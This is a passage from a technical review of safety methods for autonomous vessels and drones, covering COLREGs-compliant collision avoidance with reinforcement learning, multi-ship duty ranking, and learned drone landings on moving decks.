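- If the other ship is ahead and coming closer, turn 90 degrees. Steering for its stern would mean heading almost straight at it.
- If the other ship is nearly behind and still some way off, speed up, but only if the reachable set shows that this will be enough.
- Otherwise, steer behind the other ship's stern.

The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than two ship lengths distant.

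Krasowski and Althoff can't prove that the emergency manoeuvres prevent a collision, because the COLREGs require the ship to minimise the risk without defining precisely what that means. They do prove that the controller switches to the emergency manoeuvre when the formula requires it. "Provable" in the title therefore refers to following the formal rules, while the absence of collisions was observed in tests.

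The reachable set also depends on the assumed limits, which look too low for some ships. When the researchers' simulated ship makes its fastest ordinary turn at 5 metres per second, it accelerates sideways at 0.09 metres per second squared, twice the assumed maximum. Another ship of the same type could therefore leave the predicted region. This problem wouldn't show up in the tests, because the other ships in the constructed encounters hardly turned.

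### Removing forbidden actions

The policy can choose from 49 combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates, plus an emergency manoeuvre. (Krasowski and Althoff count 49 actions with the emergency manoeuvre included, but their lists add up to 50.) Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. When there is no conflict, all 49 combinations are available. A stand-on ship can only hold its course and speed. A give-way ship can choose only turns that passed the search, and a ship in an emergency can only perform the emergency manoeuvre.

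Unlike a safety filter, a mask can't cause training to credit a reward to the wrong command, because the ship carries out the command the policy chose.

The mask also leaves the learned policy at most a few turns to choose from in an encounter, so its main task is to reach the goal when no rule applies. This division is sensible, but the safety results measure the hand-built rules more than the learning.

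### The test on 2,000 encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in real traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff created 2,000 of them for training and testing. In each, a 175-metre container ship and one other ship started with speeds of 3 to 7 metres per second, about 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the point where they would come closest. The other ship kept an almost steady course and didn't react. The container ship's goal was about 4.5 kilometres from its start.

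The researchers held out 30 per cent of the encounters for testing and trained three kinds of policy on the rest. The first received a penalty for collisions. The second also received a reward term for following the COLREGs, which is the usual approach. The third had the same reward as the second, but trained with the mask. They trained each kind of policy ten times with different random seeds, then tested the first two kinds with and without the mask.

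| Policy | Mask in the test | Reached the goal (%) | Collided (%) | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision penalty | Off | 86.8 | 3.13 | 2.65 |
| COLREGs reward | Off | 90.7 | 2.85 | 2.24 |
| Collision penalty | On | 44.0 | 0 | 0 |
| COLREGs reward | On | 47.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with the mask | On | 86.3 | 0 | 0 |

The COLREGs reward hardly reduced collisions. The policy trained with it had about 170 collisions in 6,000 test runs (2.85 per cent), compared with about 190 for the policy trained with only the collision penalty. It also committed more than two rule violations per run. This figure overstates the number of separate mistakes, because a stand-on ship that strays from its course adds a violation at every ten-second step.

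The policy trained with the mask had no collisions or violations in training or in the test. The two kinds of policy trained without it collided in about 5 per cent of runs throughout training. However, the mask slightly lowered the success rate and made runs longer, at 647 seconds on average compared with 544 for the policy with the COLREGs reward. The masked policy missed its goal in 13.7 per cent of runs, because it ran out of time, stopped or left the area.

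Switching the mask on after training reduced performance far more. The policy with the COLREGs reward then reached its goal in only 47.6 per cent of runs. Krasowski and Althoff suggest this is probably because the mask takes the ship into situations that were rare or absent in training. A long turn to the right, for example, might leave the ship far from its usual route, and the policy would not have learned how to return. This is a strong reason to train with the mask on if the ship will operate under one.

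#### Recorded traffic

The researchers also searched a month of ship-tracking data from three areas off the US coast and found 49 critical encounters. In each encounter, they replaced one of the two ships with their simulated container ship, while the other followed its recorded path.

The mask lowered success rates much less in the recorded encounters than in the constructed ones. With the mask on, the success rate of the policy with the COLREGs reward fell from 84.7 to 82.4 per cent, and that of the policy with only a collision penalty fell from 83.1 to 78.3 per cent. The policy trained with the mask reached its goal in 78.2 per cent of runs, and the differences between the three masked versions were not statistically significant. The recorded encounters seem to have been easier, since the emergency controller was active for 2 to 3 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent in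 the constructed encounters.

No masked ship collided in the recorded encounters, but this is weak evidence that the mask prevents collisions, because the unmasked policies collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41 per cent).

#### What the proof assumes

The proof covers one autonomous ship and one other vessel, both under engine power, on open sea with no islands, shallows or traffic lanes. The autonomous ship knows the other vessel's position and speed perfectly and moves exactly as its model predicts, so wind and current have no effect. No rule applies at the start.

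Even under these assumptions, a ship that detects an encounter too late may have no manoeuvre that satisfies the formula, and the mask would then block every turn. Krasowski and Althoff set the timings by hand to avoid this, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved that the rules can always be satisfied.

### Why the proof stops at two vessels

Suppose a faster ship is overtaking ours from behind while another ship is crossing from the right. Our ship is the stand-on vessel for the overtaking ship, so it must hold its course, but it is also the give-way vessel for the crossing ship, so it must turn right. If we compute a separate action mask for each neighbour, one mask permits only holding course and the other permits only right turns, which leaves no action that both permit.

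The conflict here is purely legal. The vessel may have plenty of space, unlike the middle boat in the narrow channel, which had no safe command because it had run out. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above following the encounter rules, but they don't specify which duty to break when two conflict. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limited their method to two vessels. They argue that regulators need to specify which duty takes priority, because nobody can prove that a ship complies without a rule to check it against.

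One approach is to let the policy learn a compromise between conflicting duties. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) trained a policy for a simulated 320-metre tanker with a reward that includes the COLREGs. Its neural network can handle any number of nearby ships. They report that the tanker reached its destination without a collision in every test, including 18 standard encounters with several ships. This is a good result in a calm simulated sea, but the method offers no guarantee. When two duties conflict, the outcome depends on how the reward terms add up, and an inspector can't easily tell in advance which duty the ship will break.

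*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner with no learned parts. The planner rules out a cone of velocities for each nearby ship, and the COLREGs determine which side of the cone it must choose a velocity from. It then solves a quadratic program, much like a barrier filter does, to find the permitted velocity closest to the desired one.

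The cones also allow for errors in the other ships' estimated positions and speeds. If a ship 2 kilometres away needs 500 metres of clearance, its cone extends 14.5 degrees to either side. An uncertainty of 100 metres in its position widens this to 17.5 degrees. When several ships are nearby, wider cones are more likely to leave no permitted velocity, in which case the planner slows the ship to a stop. However, a stand-on vessel that stops is breaking its duty to keep its speed, and a large ship may need several kilometres to stop.

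### Ranking the duties

In October 2026, Lercher and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, proposed a more direct solution to the multi-vessel problem. Their method, again not a learned policy, searches lists of possible trajectories for a combination that follows a ranking of legal concerns.

Their ranking for the COLREGs puts avoiding collisions first. Give-way and stand-on duties come below that, unranked relative to each other because the law doesn't rank them. Each ship gets a score for every duty it has towards every other ship. The score is zero if the ship fulfils the duty and becomes more negative the worse the violation. The collision score depends on the speed at which the ships meet, so a slower collision scores better than a faster one.

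One trajectory is better than another if at least one of its scores is better and, for every score that is worse, a more important score is better. In our example, holding course breaks the give-way duty and turning right breaks the stand-on duty. If neither leads to a collision and the other scores are the same, neither trajectory is better, so both are acceptable under the ranking. If holding course would cause a collision that turning avoids, turning is better.

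The best trajectory for one ship depends on what the others do, so the researchers treat the encounter as a game. A combination of trajectories is legal if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no ship could do better under the ranking by changing only its own trajectory.

Each ship's operator can add private goals, such as a shorter route, as long as they rank below the legal duties. Lercher and colleagues prove that such goals can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so they can't make an illegal combination acceptable. In an encounter where each of three ships had another on its right, 102 combinations were legal, and 17 remained after the researchers gave each ship a destination and a preference for short routes. A public scoring rule then selects the combination with the least serious violations overall.

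#### Agreeing on a combination

The ships need to agree on a combination without revealing their private goals. In one method, each ship broadcasts every combination that is an equilibrium according to what it knows, and the ships keep only those that all have proposed. This always finds the best combination but takes many messages, 159 in the three-ship encounter and 271 in one with four ships.

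A less demanding method has the ships take turns improving their own trajectories until no trajectory changes. It needed between 11 and 18 messages on average. However, it can end with a worse combination of trajectories, and the researchers haven't proved that it will always end. With 20 different starting points, it found the best combination in three of four encounters and came close in the fourth.

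#### Which duties the ships broke

Lercher and colleagues tested seven simulated encounters. The table shows how many duties the ships broke in the selected combination.

| Encounter | Ships | Stand-on duties broken | Give-way duties broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, one fishing vessel | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, one fishing vessel | 3 | 1 | 0 |
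| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four ships of different classes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No ships collided. In the triangle, all three ships turned right to give way, so each broke its duty to hold course for another ship. This outcome seems sensible, but a rule requiring every ship to meet every duty would forbid it.

The researchers classify all 13 violations as forced, meaning that the ship couldn't have improved on that duty without doing worse on another one of higher or unranked priority. But the check changes only one ship's trajectory at a time, so two ships might have done better by changing theirs together. It also considers only the trajectories on each ship's list, and a longer list might have included a better one.

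The same check can identify a ship that ignores the rules. In each of four tests, one ship went straight for its goal at full speed whatever the others did. The method identified this ship in three of the tests, although the abstract states that it did so in all cases. The exception is fair, because the rules required the ship in the fourth test to hold its course in its encounters with both other ships, so going straight ahead was legal.

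The method is far from ready for use on ships. Each ship has to commit to a complete trajectory before the encounter begins, and can't revise it if something unexpected happens. The program checks every combination of candidate trajectories. There were 164,934 in the largest encounter, and the number grows exponentially with the number of ships. All the ships also have to exchange their candidate trajectories, which a fishing boat with a human crew is unlikely to do.

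The ranking may turn out to be more useful than the planner. It supplies the instruction that Krasowski and Althoff lacked, and regulators could refine it without redesigning the whole system. For example, Lercher and colleagues added the COLREGs' hierarchy of vessel types, which requires engine-powered vessels to keep clear of fishing vessels. This reduced the number of legal combinations in the triangle with a fishing vessel from 92 to 50. In all 42 excluded combinations, an engine-powered ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

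### On the water with a boat that breaks the rules

All these tests took place in simulation. Gonzalez and colleagues applied the COLREGs to real boats in river trials, but the boats didn't learn the rules. Evolution produced only the rescue behaviour. A separate, hand-written program handled the COLREGs for each pair of boats, and another kept the boats inside the operating area.

Each program, including the evolved neural network, scores the possible headings and speeds. The boat multiplies the scores by fixed weights, adds them up and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the network gives 100 points for going straight ahead and 20 for turning right, while the COLREGs program gives 0 and 100. With equal weights, the boat turns right. With a weight of 60 per cent for the network and 40 per cent for the COLREGs program, it goes straight ahead, by 60 points to 52. The COLREGs are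 therefore a soft constraint, which a strong enough preference for reaching a swimmer can override. The researchers chose this deliberately so that boats can break the rules if necessary to save someone from drowning.

In eight trials, four boats searched for 20 simulated swimmers. In four of the trials, a person steered a fifth boat to obstruct the others, deliberately breaking the right-of-way rules to create dangerous situations, which had not occurred in the networks' training. Half of the trials used the evolved networks and half used the hand-written rescue rule.

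The disruptive boat hardly affected the rescues. The boats reached 74 of 80 swimmers within five minutes with it present and 75 of 80 without it. But the number of encounters closer than eight metres rose from 5 without it to 17 with it. Only one encounter in each set was closer than four metres.

The evolved networks had 8 encounters within eight metres, compared with 14 for the hand-written rule, and reached 73 swimmers, compared with 76. The way evolution scored the networks may partly explain the lower number of encounters. A network received credit only for swimmers the team would have missed without its boat. Two boats that visited the same swimmer earned nothing for it, so the boats learned to spread out.

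These trials provide some evidence that the boats can cope with a hostile driver, but they don't show how well the boats obeyed the COLREGs, because Gonzalez and colleagues measured distances and rescues and didn't count rule violations. A boat can pass 20 metres from another and still have turned the wrong way. The barrier filter was also on throughout, so it may be partly responsible for the boats avoiding collisions.

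## Landing drones on moving vessels

The methods described so far keep vehicles apart, but a drone has to touch a boat to land on it, so a minimum distance can't serve as the safety limit. Safety instead depends on the relative speed of the drone and deck at contact, how far the deck tilts, and whether the drone comes down in the right place. At sea, the relative speed and tilt depend on how the deck moves in the next second or two, which no sensor on the drone can measure.

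### From approach to motor cut-off

During the approach, the drone usually finds the deck with a camera and a printed marker, which spray on the lens can hide. In *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that uses up to 25 distinctive points anywhere on the deck instead of one fixed marker. They randomly removed the data for 20 per cent of the points at every training step. This should help when spray hides part of the picture, although they report no test with water on the lens.

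The drone then has to stay above the deck while the wind pushes it around. Air becomes turbulent as it passes over a ship's superstructure, so the gusts can change abruptly just as the drone gets close. Saj, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Vision-based Ship Landing of UAVs*. They trained a policy in randomly varied simulated winds, then used it to land a real drone on a model ship in gusts of up to 5 metres per second from a drum fan. The drone landed safely in every wind they tried, but the model ship was stationary in those trials, and a fan doesn't reproduce the wake of a superstructure.

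Saj and colleagues advise against making a drone copy the deck's movements while tracking it, because matching a complicated motion can destabilise the drone, and close to the deck a small error can cause a crash. Navy helicopter pilots use a gyro-stabilised bar, which stays level while the ship rolls, to keep steady, and then descend without following the deck. The policy that Saj and colleagues trained works in a similar way, steering the drone forwards and sideways while a separate command brings it down.

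A drone that ignores heave, the deck's movement up and down, can land too hard. If it descends at a steady 0.5 metres per second, it meets a rising deck faster than that and a falling deck more slowly. The deck rises about as often as it falls, so roughly half of such landings are too hard, as Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) found in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* using a recording of a real ship's heave. Roll and pitch tilt the deck, so a drone that comes down level lands on one leg and may strike the deck with a propeller. Many controllers therefore wait for a lull in the deck's motion before the final descent.

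An ordinary autopilot switches off the motors once the drone has stopped moving, but a drone on a heaving deck never stops moving. Its propellers would keep turning, and it could slide or tip over even after a gentle touchdown. Shankar and colleagues therefore cut the motors when the landing gear is within 7 centimetres of the deck and let the drone drop the rest of the way.

### Training with six seconds of the future

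Shankar and colleagues trained a policy to time the drone's descent. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the drone's position, velocity and attitude relative to the deck, the direction of gravity and its previous command. It outputs a velocity and a turning rate, which an ordinary autopilot carries out.

During training, the critic also receives the height of the deck over the next six seconds, which the simulator can supply because it replays half-hour recordings of ship motion. If the drone starts descending just before the deck rises, the critic can predict the hard landing immediately, so the training program can distinguish a badly timed descent from an unlucky one. The policy never receives these future heights, but it has a memory and can learn which recent deck movements tend to come before a rise. Versions of the policy without a memory never learned to land.

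The forecast seems to be essential. In simulation, a policy whose critic lacked it landed no more gently than a hand-tuned controller.

#### A barrier that allows contact

The method also uses a barrier function, with a limit on speed in place of a required distance:

h = clearance − (closing speed² − 0.3²) ÷ (2 × 0.7)

Clearance is the height of the landing gear above the deck. Braking distance is the distance the drone needs to slow to 0.3 metres per second relative to the deck, if it can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. A drone descending at 0.5 metres per second towards a still deck needs 11 centimetres. If the deck is rising at 0.3 metres per second, the closing speed is 0.8 metres per second and the drone needs 39 centimetres.

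During training, the reward includes a penalty whenever h is negative. This cut the median contact speed in simulation from 0.077 to 0.044 metres per second. Since a penalty can't stop a bad descent that has already begun, Shankar and colleagues also check the barrier in flight. The filter takes over if, on three checks in a row, h has reached zero or is falling too fast to satisfy the barrier condition. The drone then climbs, hovers for four seconds and tries again with its memory cleared.

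This filter abandons the descent, whereas the filters described earlier make the smallest safe correction. In that respect, it is closer to run-time assurance, with the barrier as the monitor and hovering as the backup.

### Fifty-one landings on a machine that heaves

The researchers tested the policy with a 3.2-kilogram quadrotor above an indoor platform that moved up and down by as much as 0.70 metres, with an average period of 7.5 seconds. The platform replayed a recording that they had kept out of training, but that came from the same dataset and was scaled to the same height. In 31 trials, a motion-capture system in the room measured the positions of the drone and platform. In the other 20, the drone relied on its own camera and a marker on the platform.

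| | Motion capture | Onboard camera |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 31 | 20 |
| Landed | 31 | 20 |
| Landed at the first attempt | 24 (77%) | 10 (50%) |
| Median time to contact (s) | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Mean closing speed at motor cut-off (m/s) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Mean closing speed at contact (m/s) | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Cut-off at 0.5 m/s or less | 30 | 19 |

Every trial ended with the drone on the deck, which is impressive for a policy trained almost entirely in simulation. ("Verification and testing before deployment" discusses how much can be concluded from 51 landings.) But the success criterion is generous. Shankar and colleagues apply their limit of 0.5 metres per second when the motors cut out, because the policy has no control after that. At contact, about 0.2 seconds later, the average landing speed was over the limit.

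Landing at 0.63 metres per second probably did the drone no harm, since an object dropped from 2 centimetres lands at that speed. A larger drone might tolerate it less well. Three of the camera landings ended at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the closing speed at cut-off was below 0.1, because those drones fell for longer before reaching the deck. A lower cut-off height might have softened those landings, but a better policy wouldn't have helped much.

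The policy landed the drone without waiting for the deck to settle. At contact, the deck was moving at about its median speed for the approach, so the drone seems to have followed the heave continuously and landed whenever it reached the deck.

#### Half a second late

The camera-guided drone needed more retries because its estimate of vertical speed lagged by about 0.49 seconds. At motor cut-off, it estimated the average closing speed at 0.53 metres per second, but the true average was 0.27. In all ten camera trials that needed a second attempt, the filter aborted while the true margin was still positive. The margin would have run out within the next 0.6 seconds in two of those trials, and the other eight aborts were false alarms.

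Shankar and colleagues point out that these errors were on the safe side and added only a few seconds. However, a delay doesn't always make a filter more cautious. If the deck starts to rise in the last half second, the filter detects the movement too late.

In one camera trial, the speed estimate failed and read zero throughout the descent. The filter used the same estimate, so it didn't abort, and the motors cut out at 0.543 metres per second. This was only slightly over the limit, but the failure is more worrying than the false alarms because a filter that shares its sensors with the policy can't protect the drone from a fault in those sensors.

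The platform moved only up and down, with no tilt and no wind. Shankar and colleagues plan to add both.

### Decks that tilt

Angelis and colleagues tested their policy on a tilting deck, using only equipment on board the drone. Their network works out the relative motion from how points shift between two successive camera images, without being given the deck's position. They count a landing as successful if it is within 1 metre of the centre, within 10 degrees of the deck's angle and no faster than 1.5 metres per second, three times the speed that Shankar and colleagues allow.

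In simulation, with tilts of up to 30 degrees and up to 5 metres of heave, versions of this policy succeeded in 63 and 74 per cent of landings. An MPC controller that forecast the deck's motion succeeded in about 49 per cent. On a real motion platform that rolled up to 20 degrees to either side, the policy met all the limits in 58 per cent of 358 trials. When it missed them, it was usually because the drone's tilt did not match the platform's. The drone still ended up on the platform in about 97 per cent of trials. On a float in a pool with waves made by hand, the policy met the limits in 48 of 53 trials, but the float heaved by only 13 centimetres. This system has no filter to abort a bad descent.

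#### WaveLander

*WaveLander* (Li, Sit and colleagues, 2026) limits the policy to controlling the drone's vertical speed, based on the drone's height above the deck, the deck's tilt and how fast each is changing. An ordinary controller keeps the drone centred.

The reward for vertical movement is proportional to the descent speed multiplied by

α = 1 − 2 × nearness × badness of tilt

Nearness rises from almost 0 far above the deck to 1 at the deck, and badness of tilt rises from 0 to 1 as the deck tilts beyond about 4.6 degrees. High above the deck, α is close to 1 and descending earns points whatever the tilt. Just above a badly tilted deck, α is close to −1, so descending loses points and climbing earns them. With the published settings, α changes sign about 76 centimetres above a badly tilted deck. The policy can therefore learn to descend, hold or retreat without a hand-written rule for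 switching between them.

In simulation, Li, Sit and colleagues counted a landing as successful if the drone's tilt differed from the deck's by at most 5.7 degrees. They ran 100 landings for each of two drone models and compared WaveLander with a steady descent at 0.3 metres per second.

| Largest roll and pitch | WaveLander (%) | Steady descent (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30° | 66 and 76 | 33 and 27 |
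| 40° | 60 and 54 | 14 and 21 |
| 60° | 39 and 30 | 8 and 5 |

Timing clearly helps, but even in the mildest of these conditions between a quarter and a third of landings failed. The measure also leaves out impact speed. The researchers claim that the policy generalises to unseen disturbances and describe the 60-degree case as a stress test. However, they don't give the largest tilt used in training, so it is unclear how far the test went beyond the training conditions. A success rate of 30 to 39 per cent would be too low for landing in such seas anyway.

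WaveLander has also landed a real drone in waves of 0.8 to 0.9 metres, with gusts of up to 18 knots (9 metres per second). Li, Sit and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

### Catching the drone with a robot arm

A ship could also catch the drone before it reaches the deck. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone and a ship-mounted robot arm to meet in mid-air. The arm can compensate for the ship's small movements, and the drone avoids the turbulence its rotors create close to a deck.

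The drone and the arm have separate policies but share the task of meeting. A third agent earns reward when they fail. It controls the wind, which also drives the waves that move the ship. If this agent learned to blow the drone away every time, the other two would learn nothing, so the program targets a win rate of about 30 per cent for it. The program raises the turbulence by 5 per cent if the agent wins less than 20 per cent of the time and lowers it by 5 per cent if the agent wins more than 40 per cent.

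Training starts in still air with the arm frozen, so the drone can first learn to fly to it. Wind is added later, and waves only in the last stage.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this with training in random wind, a form of domain randomisation (see "Why a controller that is safe in simulation can fail outside it"). They trained ten pairs of policies with each method and tested each pair 10,000 times in every sea state (higher numbers mean rougher seas). The table gives median success rates.

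| Sea state | In training? | Wind opponent (%) | Random wind (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (no wind or waves) | Yes | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| 4 | Yes | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| 5 | Yes | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| 7 | No | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| 8 | No | 79.3 | 65.4 |
| 10 | No | 60.0 | 45.9 |

The best result, 97.5 per cent, is for a calm sea. Within the training range the two methods performed about equally, but in the roughest seas the policies trained against the wind opponent were ahead by 14 percentage points (the abstract gives up to 16). The comparison is fair and, if anything, favours the other policies, because the tests used the same kind of random wind they had trained in. The policies trained against the wind opponent flew more cautiously and took a few seconds longer. "Sea state 10" is best understood as a label for the strongest simulated turbulence, since the standard scale stops at 9.

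The simulated capture is much easier than a real one. There is no gripper, and the drone only has to stay within half a metre of the end of the arm for three seconds, at less than 3 metres per second. Both policies also receive the wind as an input, which a real drone would have to estimate. The study is good evidence that a learning opponent can make policies more robust, but it doesn't show that an arm can catch a drone at sea.

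### Agreeing on a place and a time

The main alternative to a learned policy is distributed MPC, in which the vessel and the drone each plan their own movements and agree on where to meet. *A Time and Place to Land* (Stephenson, Stewart and Greeff, 2024) describes such a method. Each vehicle repeatedly solves a planning problem that includes its own proposed meeting point. The problem penalizes the effort of getting there, the distance between the two vehicles' proposals, and the predicted tilt. The vehicles exchange only their proposals, which need very little data, and adjust them until they match. When the vessel reaches the agreed place, it signals that landing is possible. The drone then lands when its model predicts a small tilt.

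The researchers tested this indoors with a palm-sized drone and a tilting platform on a ground vehicle. In calm conditions, every landing succeeded with or without the tilt costs. In harsh conditions, including the tilt costs raised the success rate by 53 per cent (apparently percentage points, or 16 more landings in 30). When only the drone considered tilt, it could choose when to land but not where, and the improvement was 17 per cent.

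The choice of landing place mattered so much partly because of the test setup. In the harsh setting, moving the platform one metre in the right direction reduced its largest tilt by 8 degrees. Open water rarely changes that much over that distance, though a boat near a shore or a breakwater might find a calmer spot. The method also requires a vessel that is free to move there and a model of the waves. *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Cooperative Multirotor Landing on Uncrewed Surface Vessel* (2024), an earlier simulation study by the same group, assumed that the model was known. In the later experiments, the vehicles did almost as well with a tilt model learned from 50 measurements. They landed 53 per cent more often than without a model, but at somewhat larger tilts.

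### Forecasting the deck

A drone can also time its landing without communicating with the vessel. The controller in *Landing a UAV in Harsh Winds and Turbulent Open Waters* (2023) observes the vessel's motion, forecasts it and plans a landing with MPC. According to Shankar and colleagues, in experiments on the water it landed the drone at close to zero roll and pitch using a forecast of about one second. The controller assumes that the deck hardly moves up and down, so it does not deal with the vertical motion that their own policy addresses.

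Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) forecast the vessel's motion in *SpecFuse* by breaking its recent motion into a sum of regular waves and correcting the size and timing of each wave with new sensor readings. A model predictive controller then uses the forecast to plan the landing. They report success in 98.7 per cent of 2,000 simulated landings and in seven of eight landings on a lake. The vessel has to send its motion data to the drone, so the drone would lose the forecast if the radio link failed.

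*Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasting with reinforcement learning. A neural network predicts the next second of the vessel's roll and pitch from the previous two, and a learned policy uses the prediction to set the drone's vertical speed. In one simulated run with recorded vessel motion, the policy switched from descending to climbing about a second before the deck tilted sharply.

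The one-second forecast looks like a sensible addition to WaveLander, which has to infer the deck's future motion from its past. But the researchers report no landing success rate and don't compare the same policy with and without the forecast, so we can't tell how much it helps. The forecast also covers only the last 80 centimetres of a descent at the policy's top speed.

The table shows the most realistic test of each method.

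| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a forecast, no communication | Open water | Landed with little tilt |
| SpecFuse | Lake | 7 of 8 landed |
| WaveLander | One test in real waves | Landed |
| Angelis and colleagues | Float in a pool | 48 of 53 within all limits |
| Shankar and colleagues | Indoor platform, heave only | 51 of 51 landed, 49 within the speed limit |
| Stephenson and colleagues | Indoor platform, tilt only | 53 per cent more successful landings in harsh conditions |
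| Saj and colleagues | Model ship and fan | Landed in all winds tried |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Simulation with recorded motion | No success rate |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulation | 94 to 97.5 per cent in familiar sea states |

Forecasting and model predictive control (MPC) have a stronger record on open water than learned policies, though it rests on only eight lake landings. Learned policies have made far more real landings overall, but nearly all were on platforms or in a pool.

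### Who calls off a landing

In Shankar and colleagues' system, the filter on the drone determines when to abort. WaveLander has no separate filter to intervene if the learned policy fails to retreat. In SpecFuse, the drone hovers if confidence in the forecast drops below 80 per cent or the battery voltage gets too low. Hovering is a reasonable response to a poor forecast, but a drone with a nearly empty battery can't hover for long. It needs somewhere else to land, or a rule for accepting a rougher touchdown.

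Retries also drain the battery. Two of the motion-capture landings took five attempts, with at least four seconds of hovering after each abort. A drone returning at the end of a mission may not have enough charge for that, so the abort rule should depend on the remaining charge.

Stephenson and colleagues have the drone wait for the vessel to signal that landing is possible before it starts its final descent. That seems a good principle for a crewed ship as well, because the crew may know of a reason to stop that the drone's sensors would miss, such as a planned turn or somebody walking onto the deck. The crew could call off an approach that takes seven seconds, but they couldn't react in time if the deck started rising in the last half second. The drone therefore has to decide whether to abort at that stage, which is possible only until its motors cut out.

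## Why a controller that is safe in simulation can fail outside it

The landing policies were trained in simulators, and the real trials exposed effects the simulators had left out, such as a half-second lag in the speed estimate. This difference between a simulator and the world, called the sim-to-real gap, affects proofs as well as policies. The proof behind a safety filter assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, the filter has correct positions, messages arrive on time, and other vehicles stay within stated limits. If any of these assumptions fails, the proof no longer applies, and the filter's calculations may not show it.

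### Water, air and the motion model

If a boat's model leaves out a cross-current of 0.5 metres per second, the boat will be 30 metres to the side of its predicted path after a minute. A controller that keeps measuring the boat's position can steer it back, but a filter that plans ahead may already have approved a path that passes 20 metres from a pier. Waves are harder to allow for than a steady current because their push changes from second to second.

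A quadrotor pushes air downwards, and this downwash pushes down and shakes a second drone that flies through it. *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems* (2025) measured the forces between two quadrotors at different separations and found that the flow spreads out like a turbulent jet. Teams have usually avoided the zones where downwash is strong, which rules out tight vertical formations.

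A simulator that models such details is slow, especially for a large team. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, tried to correct a fast one instead. Their fast simulator treats each drone as a point that can accelerate sideways almost at once, but a real drone has to tilt first. Policies trained in the fast simulator therefore tend to over-correct. They flew single drones in a more accurate simulator, trained a small network to predict the difference in acceleration between the two simulators, and added this correction to the fast one. In all 24 combinations of four tasks and six team sizes, policies trained with the correction did better in the more accurate simulator than policies trained without it.

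The correction comes from drones flying alone, so it can't account for downwash from a teammate. Downwash matters most in crowded teams, and the teams in this study had up to 18 drones. The "real" vehicles were also simulated, so we don't yet know how well the method works on hardware.

### Wrong positions

A barrier filter calculates its safety margin from estimated positions, so the margin can look sufficient until the moment of a collision. If satellite positioning is off by 2 metres for each of two boats, the estimated distance between them can be 4 metres too large. Errors that affect both receivers equally cancel out, but signals reflected off a bridge or a quay may cause an error in only one.

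Waves reflect some of a radar's pulses, and these echoes, called clutter, can hide a small boat or look like one. Engineers can set the system to ignore weak echoes, but it may then miss a kayak. If it accepts them, the vessel may swerve to avoid waves it mistakes for boats.

Drones flying indoors have no satellite signal to correct drift in their position estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Hickling, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes two quadrotors that flew through a mock disaster site using policies trained in simulation. The drones located themselves with laser scanners, but narrow corridors offer few features for determining height, and the altitude estimate drifted. The researchers had to add measurements from a depth camera and a motion sensor to correct it. Their system then won a 2024 search-and-rescue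 competition.

In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation got a real fallen drone off the ground from various starting angles and brought it to a hover. The largest difference from the simulation was how far the drone drifted, which the researchers attributed mainly to an unreliable sensor that estimates speed from the ground's apparent motion. A little drift that hardly matters for a single drone can make a drone in a team collide with its neighbour.

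### Half a second costs four metres

Suppose two drones are closing at 8 metres per second, and half a second passes between measuring the gap and responding to it. The gap shrinks by 8 × 0.5 = 4 metres in that time. If the filter is meant to keep the drones 5 metres apart and responds to a measured gap of 5 metres, they are only 1 metre apart when it responds.

Delay can come from a drone's attitude controller as well as from radio. In a simulated test in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), one version of the controller responded about 200 milliseconds late. At 8 metres per second, the drone would travel a further 1.6 metres in that time. Adding the desired turning rate to the controller made the delay negligible.

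Late messages do less harm if they include a time and a velocity, because the receiver can work out where the sender should be by now. If the sender has held its course, there is no error, and only acceleration since the message matters. Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, base a barrier on this. Each vehicle predicts its neighbour's position from the last message and draws a sphere around it with

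radius = ½ × maximum acceleration × (time since the message)²

The neighbour must be somewhere inside the sphere, so the barrier keeps the vehicle at the required distance from the entire sphere. Researchers call this a robust barrier because it allows for every error up to a stated size.

The method suits short gaps between messages far better than long ones. For a boat that can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, the radius is only 6 centimetres after half a second. It grows to 4 metres after four seconds, the interval between messages on the acoustic link described earlier, and to 225 metres after the half minute that a fleet of eight needs for every vehicle to report. This last figure is too high because the formula ignores top speed, but even a boat limited to 2 metres per second could be 104 metres from its predicted position by then.

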